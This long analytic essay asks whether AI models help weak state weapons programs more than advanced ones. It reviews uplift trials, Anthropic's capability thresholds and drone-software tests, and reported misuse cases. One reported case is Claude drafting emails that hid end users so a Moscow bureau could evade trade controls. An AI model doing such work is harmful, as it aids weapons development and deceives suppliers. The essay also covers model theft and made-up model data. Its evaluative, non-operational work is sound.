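Most of the inputs are judgements. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values of 20 and 50 to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead today, but nobody has measured either quantity. They took the doubling times from other fields. The 36-month figure matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images, the 25-month figure is the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3, and the seven-month figure comes from the pace of the most advanced AI systems. None of these figures measures how quickly AI is becoming more useful to people building a bomb, and that rate could be much slower.

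The attempt rate has slightly more support. Allison and Herzog reasoned that about ten technically advanced states know the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have no bomb, and gave each a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program, for a combined rate of about 0.05 a year. They compared this with the four clear secret programs that inspectors and intelligence services have exposed since 1991. Leaving out the two that began before then gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. The comparison is rough because it counts only programs that somebody found.

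They based the detection formula on international inspectors' goal of a 90% chance of catching a significant diversion of nuclear material. But at the starting index of −30, the formula makes detection practically certain, which is hard to accept when inspectors largely missed Iraq's program before 1991. The assumed increase in attempts by tempted states rests, in their words, on "plausibility rather than precedent," and it is one of the inputs that affect the results most.

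In their discussion, they also overstate the benefit of raising the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula, R is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, which would fall from 90% to 85%, so the risk would drop by only about 6%. A higher minimum is still desirable.

The model's most important omission for struggling programs is whether a program can build the bomb. P affects only the chance of staying hidden and, in one version, the temptation to try. A program as hopeless as Libya's would count towards R as long as nobody noticed it. The model also doesn't distinguish weak states from strong ones, and its ten candidates are all technically advanced. It supports the claim that AI could make secret nuclear programs harder to find if detection falls behind, but it gives no reason to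 think that weak programs would gain more than strong ones.

### The Asilomar meeting

Herzog and several colleagues discussed the subject with a wider group a few months later. On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from universities, think tanks, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies may notice a new ability first but need weapons experts to judge whether it is dangerous, and that the two groups need a permanent place to meet.

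Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe a fear that a terrorist group or a "technically weak state" could use AI to bypass the material and organisational barriers to a weapon. They consider the fear legitimate, especially in synthetic biology, but think it should not dominate the field. They list fissile material, precision manufacturing, delivery systems, testing, and command and control as considerable obstacles to nuclear weapons. They think AI could eventually help "technically advanced would-be proliferators" overcome bottlenecks in making a weapon, and could help existing nuclear powers design more sophisticated warheads.

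This groups weak states with terrorists, whereas the usual ranking of attackers groups them with superpowers. Neither grouping suits a program like Iraq's in the late 1980s, which had far more than a terrorist group and far less than the Soviet Union. Shaw and colleagues have a good case on nuclear weapons, because a government without fissile material has little use for help with the later stages. But their source for the gains to advanced states is Allison and Herzog's article, so the two texts don't independently support each other.

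They see more potential for weaker programs to gain in biology. They expect AI to make biological design feel less like specialised knowledge and more like an assisted task, particularly where customers can pay remote laboratories to run experiments. A state with few skilled technicians could in principle gain a lot from such services, although it would have to trust an outside company with its work.

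The conference secretariat afterwards issued seven principles, which it wrote drawing on the discussion and which participants did not vote on. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could change incentives or "lower practical barriers to weapons use or proliferation." It is normally states that proliferate, so a company that took this seriously would have to test for more than help to beginners. Another principle pairs limits on dangerous abilities with efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the weapons. The principles are not binding, but Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for the process to continue. A second conference is due in April 2027.

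### The dispute over where to look

In a February 2026 TIME article, Hersman and Nelson say state threats are neglected partly because companies and governments hold different information. Companies have records of suspicious use but lack the classified intelligence about weapons programs that governments have. Governments understand the models less well and do not see the companies' records. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with clearance on both sides would combine the records and the intelligence.

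A partnership between intelligence agencies and AI companies would be especially useful for assessing the risk from struggling programs, because the most revealing fact about such a program is where it is stuck. An agency might know that a country's production plant keeps failing, and a company could then test whether its model helps with that kind of failure. Without that information, the company would probably test the model on questions beginners ask.

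In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni doubts that the partnerships will happen and thinks the worry is exaggerated. He asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want an AI model to develop a novel biological weapon when well-known agents would serve them well. An unengineered agent might even be harder to trace to its maker. He would rather gather intelligence on particular states and groups than try to regulate AI.

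Mauroni's point about novel weapons is persuasive, but a government that is still failing to produce an old weapon needs help with the old one. Using arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's 2005 list of requirements, he concedes that an unrestricted model could help people handle an organism, grow it properly, store it and produce more of it. He thinks the big remaining obstacles are obtaining the right strain and dispersing the product. Those two are probably enough to stop a lone attacker. A state has better access to strains through its own hospitals and veterinary institutes, and it has engineers and test sites for work on dispersal. Iraq had all of these by the late 1980s, but its munitions were still crude.

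## Whether AI helps experts or beginners more

An AI model can help people in proportion to the skill they already have, which would put advanced weapons programs further ahead of struggling ones, or it can supply skill they lack, which would let struggling programs catch up. Much of the disagreement about which states would gain from AI is about which effect is larger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner has 10 points of ability, a struggling program has 40 and an advanced program has 90. A model that replaces skill would raise anyone below 60 points to 60, while a model that multiplies skill would increase each user's ability by half.

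| | Without AI | If AI replaces skill | If AI multiplies skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Struggling program | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced program | 90 | 90 | 135 |

The struggling program reaches 60 points whether AI replaces skill or multiplies it. Its distance from the advanced program shrinks from 50 points to 30 in the first case and grows to 75 in the second. But if a working weapon takes 50 points, the struggling program gets one in both cases, while the beginner gets one only if AI replaces skill. Other numbers would give different results. But a weak program's neighbours care mainly about whether it can make the weapon at all, and which effect is larger matters less for that question.

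### Beginners in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks without being taught the techniques. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. A random half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the rest had only the internet.

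Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

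The results on individual tasks were more informative. With AI, 69% of participants grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it, but probably did not triple it. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

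These participants had equipment like a state program's but skills like a lone attacker's. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, and they did not have to buy anything or hide from anyone. Their small gain is therefore evidence against the idea that a laboratory and a good model are enough by themselves. It is much weaker evidence of what a government's trained biologists would gain in the same laboratory.

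Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI, and found no clear difference on the cell-growing task. But all participants had at most two weeks of practice in the main techniques, so the check compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

The models' mistakes are one possible reason skill might matter over a wider range. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that the result may have been weak because novices, unlike experts, cannot recognise such errors and ask better follow-up questions, but they did not test this. Participants may also have needed more practice with AI, although those who used it more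 did no better at growing cells.

The trial is also a reason to distrust predictions about which steps are hard. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI managed it. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates for the full sequence of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but it proved much harder than that. If experts misjudge the barriers in an open laboratory, they are unlikely to do better at guessing those in a secret weapons plant.

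### Larger gains on paper

Written tests have shown larger gains. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists this as the only human trial of its kind that any of them had reported by July 2025. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those with only the internet. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.7. Every plan in the Opus group still contained critical failures.

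The ratio of 2.5 is not directly comparable with the laboratory estimate of 1.4, because the tasks, participants and models differed. Even if the same people wrote the plans and did the experiments, the gains in planning would look larger, because a mostly correct plan can still earn marks, while one wrong step often makes an experiment fail.

Models also beat experts on many written questions. On a test of practical virology knowledge that includes images, experts averaged 22%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on the same test, but the beginners in their study still gained little from using them. A model may be able to answer a well-posed question, but a beginner first has to work out what to ask.

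### What trained scientists gained

The virus trial of Claude Opus 4.6 does not show how much the model helped. The scientists' answers averaged 5.6 critical failures, but Anthropic compared them with a pass mark rather than with answers from similar scientists who had no model.

Red-teamers (specialists who probe a model for dangerous abilities) found that Opus 4.6 offered few original insights, but they still called it a "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research. A program trying to copy a weapon from the 1950s needs little originality, so the model's overconfidence and poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing would be more serious problems.

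Participants in later tests more closely resembled the staff of a struggling program. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the test report released with the model in June 2026), Anthropic describes a trial in which chemists with doctorates planned work on a novel chemical agent. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic also calls them non-experts, presumably because they had no weapons experience, which would make them what Zhang calls "sub-experts."

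The chemists with the model did significantly better than those without it. They mostly rated its help as moderate and felt it had made up for expertise they lacked. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can supply missing knowledge to people with scientific training, but the evidence is very thin, because the control group had only three people and nobody made anything. The plans also ran into problems of physics and scaling up that the model could not solve, and many struggling programs need help with scaling up.

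In the same set of chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model performed better for users with more expertise. This describes how good the results were, not how much the model improved them, so it doesn't show that experts gain more. An expert who produces excellent work with a model might have produced very good work alone, while a mid-skilled chemist might produce worse work with the model but improve more. To compare the gains, a trial would need people at several skill levels, with a control group at each level.

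### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic ran a tabletop exercise on a beneficial problem, protecting rice against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to write a plan using Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The judges estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

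Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but six pairs are too few to show that the generalists were better. If all six had been equally good, the generalists would have taken the top two places by chance about one time in five. Every pair used AI, so the exercise doesn't measure how much specialists and generalists would have differed without it.

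A repeat with the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a less dramatic result. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that two specialists scored marginally higher than three generalists, and that the judges could not reliably tell which group had written which plans. The best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. The specialists' remaining advantage came from details, such as a conflict the model had not pointed out between two parts of a design.

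Both exercises suggest that a good model can bring a trained scientist close to the level of a specialist in a neighbouring field, at least in written planning. That would help a small weapons program fill gaps in its staff. However, each biologist worked with an AI expert, and a government would have to find such experts and clear them for secret work. The exercises also stopped before any production work.

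### The skill needed to catch mistakes

People who can check a model's work get more out of it. The testers of Anthropic's Mythos 5 found arithmetic errors, invented data and estimates that changed between sessions. The model gave made-up figures as confidently as ones it had looked up, and users could tell them apart only by redoing the calculation. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued anyway, and it recovered poorly when a user pointed out a mistake.

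Anthropic observed that users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to attempt a dangerous design. The fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions, and experts rated their plans as only marginally feasible.

A struggling program's staff could catch some of these errors but not all. Any competent chemist can redo a calculation, even without weapons experience. Seeing that a reasonable-looking plan will fail at a later stage is much harder and takes the kind of judgment that an advanced program's veterans have. The weaker program can partly compensate by running the experiment, but it would find the mistake only after using up time and materials, whereas a veteran might have rejected the plan in an afternoon.

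The experts disagreed on how useful Mythos 5.1 was. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model the top score, which would mean it matched a world-leading specialist. These are opinions, and an expert who enjoys working with a model may overrate it.

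### Large gains below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 only if it can substitute for a scarce, world-leading specialist across the whole path to a weapon, and it can make a team faster and more likely to succeed without meeting that standard.

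Suppose a funded team has a 10% chance of success on its own and a 50% chance if it recruits the specialist. A model that raises the team's chance to 25% makes success two and a half times as likely, but it adds only 15 of the 40 percentage points that the specialist would add.

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 fits this pattern. The company thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success." It decided against CB-2 mainly because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and had poor strategic judgment. Anthropic called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models and thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

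The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much a struggling program gains. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since it put extra restrictions on biology in Fable 5, the public version of the same model, even though the threshold did not require them.

Those restrictions matter less if a government can steal the model. Anthropic wrote in the same card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. The states most capable of stealing the model may also need its help least.

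Anthropic repeated the substance of its June warning in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and said that unrestricted access to the most capable models could accelerate those programs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report, like the June card, said that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors and still fall short of the threshold.

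Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who lacked the ability to make weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which companies were more confident about experts than about novices.

On 1 September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either, citing its lack of original ideas and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the decision depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human effort. Unlike automated tests, these can capture a user's skill. But one exercise had only five biologists and another had a handful of experts, so one unusual participant can change the result.

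### Software for conventional weapons

Engineering tests offer a different kind of evidence on this question because a model can write flight software and test it in simulation without human help. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* described three tests with a simulated small drone. The models had to write software to steer the drone into a vehicle, drop a payload near a target, and reach a destination when satellite navigation was unreliable. After each simulated flight, the model received data on the flight and could revise its code.

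The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle in the first test. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from China, and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Same vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
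| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently handle a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys. The payload test was easier. Kimi K3 came within five metres of a slowly moving target on 53% of flights, not very far behind Opus 5's 76%. In the navigation test, nearly every model completed the route when the satellite signal was good. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 still finished within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 typically ended more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly.

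Anthropic compared models with people only in the intelligence tests that it published alongside the drone results. Mythos Preview guessed where photographs were taken with a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the top players of an online geography game. The comparison is rough because the players worked from a different set of images. The drone tests have no human figure for comparison, so it is impossible to tell from them how an average engineer would have done alone or how much a model would have helped.

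Anthropic says it did not measure uplift, but the scores support a limited inference about beginners. The models worked alone, so a user who knew nothing about guidance could presumably have obtained similar software for the easiest tasks by passing on the instructions and the flight data. The model replaces skill on those tasks, but it fails on the hardest ones, where a program would still need a good engineer.

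An engineer might also get far more out of a weak model than expected from its scores. Anthropic thinks that a human partner, with web research and real test flights, could correct many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. That would favour a program with a few competent engineers and a free open-weight model over a group with the same model and no engineers. Anthropic expects the technology to give small groups expertise they lack and to strengthen states that are short of analysts or engineers. A state with a struggling missile program could be one of these.

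The simulation left out much of what makes a weapon difficult to build. Its images were simpler than a real camera's, nothing broke, and the models did not have to find or manufacture parts. It also made some tasks harder than they would be in practice, because the drone had only one modest camera and the models had no internet access. Anthropic treats the scores as a minimum for what someone could achieve with these models, which is reasonable for writing the software but not for building a working weapon.

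### Agents that use biological tools

AI agents could narrow the gap between experts and beginners in biology by operating specialised software that few biologists can use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines agents that use AI tools trained on biological data. Researchers use these tools to predict how a biological sequence will behave or to design new sequences. Running them usually takes both biological and computing knowledge, but an agent can choose a tool, prepare the data and interpret the output, so its user may need much less of either.

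The Forum, which published the brief in July 2026, expects AI to help both non-experts and experts. Non-experts could gain access to existing abilities, and sophisticated states or groups could develop more dangerous threats than before. The Forum also thinks agents might help expert actors avoid detection. The brief draws on the judgment of specialists from AI companies and biosecurity organisations, and presents no new trial. It cites early tests in which agents selected and operated several biological tools, though choosing the right tool falls far short of producing something that works.

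Struggling programs could gain in both ways Frontier Model Forum describes. A program with good biologists and no programmers could start using tools it could not use before, and its laboratory could test the results. Advanced programs are more likely to have programmers already, but they have data from their own past experiments, which would make the tools more accurate. Both kinds of program would benefit mostly in design, which would do little for a program stuck on production unless AI agents also learn to run the laboratory equipment.

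### The missing test of a trained team

Only the laboratory trial with beginners lasted for weeks and involved physical work, while the tests with trained scientists were short and done on paper. The table compares both the trial and the tests with conditions in a struggling program.

| Test | Skill of the users | Time | Physical work | People without AI for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Beginners | 8 weeks | Yes | 76 |
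| Anthropic's chemistry trial | Chemists with doctorates | Not given | No | 3 |
| Anthropic's two crop disease exercises | Biologists with doctorates, paired with AI specialists | 16 hours | No | None |
| Anthropic's drone tests | No human users | Up to 15 simulated flights | No | None |
| A struggling program | Trained staff without weapons experience | Years | Yes | Not applicable |

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Anthropic followed a well-funded team of mid-skilled scientists through months of laboratory work, with and without AI. The Amazon study left out mid-skilled scientists. A government may have run a suitable trial in secret, but people publicly debating struggling programs have to rely on tests of other groups doing other tasks.

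In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to translate its test results into how much a model would help with a complex project lasting months. It gave three reasons: it doesn't know enough about the skills of likely attackers, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The first is a particular problem for state programs, because even intelligence agencies have misjudged their skills.

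Short tests could overstate the gain to such a team. Writing a plan does not involve dealing with spoiled batches, late deliveries or faulty equipment, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tends to overlook how errors build up over a program with many steps. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

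But short tests could also understate the gain. Over several months a team can learn which of a model's answers to trust, give it the results of failed experiments and switch to better models as they appear. Hong and colleagues' participants had reached later steps more often when the trial ended, and some might have finished with more time, which a program that can keep its laboratory open for ten years would have.

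## What weapons developers have been seen doing with AI

The users in the trials described so far were volunteers or hired specialists, and none of them wanted a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes users who, in several cases, clearly wanted one. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases of work on conventional weapons (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) and five cases of biological research that could support a weapons program.

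Outsiders usually learn about these weapons programs from governments, UN panels and investigators who reconstruct the work from recovered hardware. A company that hosts an AI model can see much earlier stages, including draft documents, unfinished code and questions about what went wrong.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, so the cases can't show how common such use is. Anthropic could also describe only the users it detected. A program that tried Claude for a week, found it useless and left would look like any other lapsed customer, so the cases probably underrepresent failures to gain anything from AI. Only Anthropic read the conversations, interpreted them and decided what to withhold.

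### The guided weapons cell in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen was developing three weapons. The simplest was a guided rocket with a flight computer built from phone-grade hardware. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The third, called R2000, was a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, which would manoeuvre towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

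The group used Claude mainly for guidance, navigation and control software, which keeps a vehicle stable and steers it. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, "in place of human software engineers." The group adapted an open-source autopilot and ran flight simulations. People assigned tasks to several copies of Claude working at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code.

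The group also test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because the users returned within hours to ask Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

After a failed launch, the group went back to the model for the kind of troubleshooting help that the 400 pages at Stepnogorsk could not provide. Anthropic does not report what Claude suggested, whether the fault was in the software, or whether the group fired another rocket. The case shows that a weapons developer wanted this help and could ask for it quickly, but not whether the help was any good.

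Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models a year earlier would have been worse at optimising a drone or a missile's software. The users in the weapons cases worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, and none used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

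Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the threat with governments and other companies. By then, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, so the ban could not stop the group from using it.

### What the group could do without Claude

It is hard to tell how much Claude added in the Yemeni case, because nobody knows what the group would have done without it. The group might have hired programmers, asked a foreign sponsor for engineers or used another company's model. If it could easily have hired programmers, Claude saved it money and perhaps some time, but if the group had no other source of guidance software, Claude may have made that part of the project possible.

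Anthropic's phrase "in place of human software engineers" fits either possibility. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* calls the work "vibecoding", which it defines as producing software without knowing a programming language. That suggests the users could not program, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Anthropic does say that the users in the four weapons development cases, including this one, already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

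GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) also gives a strong interpretation of the same case in its title. The known facts better support a narrower one, in which people who could already build and launch a rocket used AI to do the programming. A beginner with the same AI account would have had no rocket to test. The builders also needed some ability to divide up the software work, run the simulations and connect the results to a real vehicle.

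The group's ambitions don't show what it can build. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that the Houthis, the movement that controls northern Yemen, are nowhere near having the production or technical capability to build hypersonic missiles. Anyone can ask Claude about a glider, but making one would require materials and factories. A country that lacks these gains little from better guidance software.

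### Why the press names the Houthis

Anthropic did not identify the users in Yemen, saying only that they were in the north of the country. Journalists inferred from context that they were Houthis. AP cited Houthi control of the territory, and JNS cited the ballistic missile's planned range, since the Houthis have used ballistic missiles against Israel and Saudi Arabia. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz considers the context clear enough to identify them.

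Some outlets present the inference as fact. Arab News' *Yemen's Houthis used Claude AI to build guided weapons* names the movement in its headline, but its text says only that the Houthis are likely to be involved. By mid-October, *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026) said that Anthropic had "admitted" the users were linked to the Houthis, but Anthropic's account of the Yemeni case contains no such admission.

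The inference is still a good one, because a group that fires rockets in territory controlled by an armed movement probably has that movement's permission. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi political bureau, told AP that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons, and that it had modern production capabilities of its own. His statement is weak evidence either way, because the Houthis would want to appear self-sufficient whether or not they had used Claude.

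Even with permission, the users could have been contractors, students or a small unit outside the main missile force. If so, their need for programming help is weak evidence of how many engineers the Houthis have.

The distinction matters because the Houthis already have long-range missiles. When they seized Yemen's capital in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. Within about a decade they were hitting targets up to 2,600 kilometres away, according to XCEPT, a conflict research programme. A 2,000-kilometre-range missile would therefore not extend their reach, but designing one themselves would be a considerable advance on assembling or firing missiles designed by others.

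Ball thinks the Houthis probably want to depend less on Iranian shipments. They had good reason to, since the Stimson Center reports that Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where their smuggling route begins, came under sustained bombardment. It also reports that Yemeni government forces intercepted three vessels in less than 20 days. A sponsored group would probably gain most from AI in this situation, because it may be losing its usual source of advice. No evidence directly connects the bombardment to the group's use of Claude.

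Software addresses only part of that dependence. XCEPT finds that the Houthis now make many of their weapons in Yemen from smuggled and imported parts, and the Stimson Center says that domestic assembly needs imported components at every level. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) reports that smuggling supplies a significant portion of what the Houthis need, including ballistic missiles, drone components and naval technology.

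The Houthis seem able to learn from outside help. Adam Baron, a researcher at the think tank New America, told AP that they have growing institutional technical skill and have made good use of Iranian expertise. An official quoted in TWZ's *Houthi Weapons Arsenal Remains a Mystery to the U.S* called them innovative rather than technologically advanced, and said that many of the weapons they put together fail when tried. Because their weapons often fail, one failed rocket is weak evidence that Claude's code was bad. Quick diagnosis of failures would also be especially valuable to them, because they learn from frequent trials.

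### Weapons work in China and Russia

The other five conventional weapons cases involved a wider range of work. The table uses Anthropic's descriptions of the users.

| Case | Who the user was | What Claude did | What the user had to show for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, defence against torpedoes | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | Wrote a specification, a proposal and parts of the control software | A technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
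| China, electronic warfare | A researcher linked to military institutions | Built software for planning attacks on radars and air defences | About 16 modules, in their twelfth version |
| China, directed-energy weapons | An editor of defence intelligence with a team of three | Gathered and analysed public information on foreign weapons | Briefings for senior leaders |
| Russia, drone swarm | A small freelance team | Wrote coordination, targeting and guidance software | Simulations, with some code running on real circuit boards |
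| Russia, procurement | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Searched for suppliers and wrote tenders and emails | Orders for a mix of military and civilian goods |

The torpedo user asked Claude to play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of the proposal, then revised it. This saved some of the time human reviewers would have spent on early drafts. The proposal was meant to persuade a Chinese manufacturer to move the system to technical certification and testing. Anthropic could not attribute the work to a particular organisation.

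The electronic warfare software identified which of an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts to jam or attack first. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data and the content of the work linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

The Russian team wanted a swarm of drones that could choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained its target recognition on combat footage from Ukraine. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic judged that the developers were freelancers, not a state entity, and that they had ties to a regional university. It connected nine accounts to them, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance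 work.

Russia could not buy some European goods directly, so the procurement manager used Claude to look for them through intermediaries in other countries. Some of the emails Claude drafted concealed who would use the goods, and briefings to the manager's director openly described the aim as avoiding trade controls. The manager also used Claude with browser automation software to collect prices for about 40 items per tender and keep the records in order. According to Anthropic, this work was fully automated and would otherwise have taken a clerk a lot of time.

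The Russian case supports Hersman and Nelson's fear that AI could help buyers get around export controls. However, Anthropic does not report how much the buyer received because of Claude, or how many suppliers refused. Some of the purchases also had little to do with weapons development, such as oxygen systems for aircrews and a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

### Whether stronger actors used AI differently

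The Chinese users used Claude for more paperwork than the Yemeni group did. The directed-energy team, for example, produced a 23-page report for leaders and other documents with appendices of about 45 pages. A developer inside a large defence industry has to write specifications, compare a design with its foreign rivals and convince several offices before anything gets built. A small group that can decide for itself to launch a rocket has less use for a 200-page proposal.

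But users in the stronger countries also asked for core technical work. The electronic warfare researcher had Claude build complex targeting software, and the Russian freelancers used it for guidance, much as the Yemeni group did. The freelancers show that a user in a country with a strong weapons industry may still work in a small team with limited means.

The more important difference may be whether the users had people who could do the work without Claude. A Chinese research institute presumably employs people who could write such software or proposals, so Claude made their work faster. In Yemen, Claude may have done work that nobody else there could do. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with this, but Anthropic had only a limited view of the Yemeni program and does not say how many engineers any of the users had available.

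China also has capable AI models of its own. The electronic warfare researcher used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, and connected the software to the internal model. Researchers with that choice can keep their most secret work on their own computers and use an American model for the rest. The conversations Anthropic saw could have involved peripheral work in the Chinese programs and central work in the Yemeni one, which would make the stronger actors' use of AI look more clerical than it is.

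None of the six users was in Iran or North Korea, and all six cases concerned conventional weapons. Much of the work of developing such weapons is engineering and software, so the cases show little about what AI could do for a government that lacks fissile material or can't produce a stable chemical agent.

### Five biological cases

The biological cases are harder to interpret because all the users appeared to be working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they meant harm. It considers the research dual-use.

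| Subject | Institutional setting | What Claude did | How the safety classifiers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original request for a grant application |
| Avian influenza | A credible research institution | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
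| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported research program | Helped build a collection of toxins and software to optimise them | Mostly allowed it |
| Several toxins | A national research program | Helped redesign them and write progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

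The chikungunya virus spreads through mosquitoes and can cause severe pain for weeks. The grant application proposed changing how well the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work, known as gain-of-function research, can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

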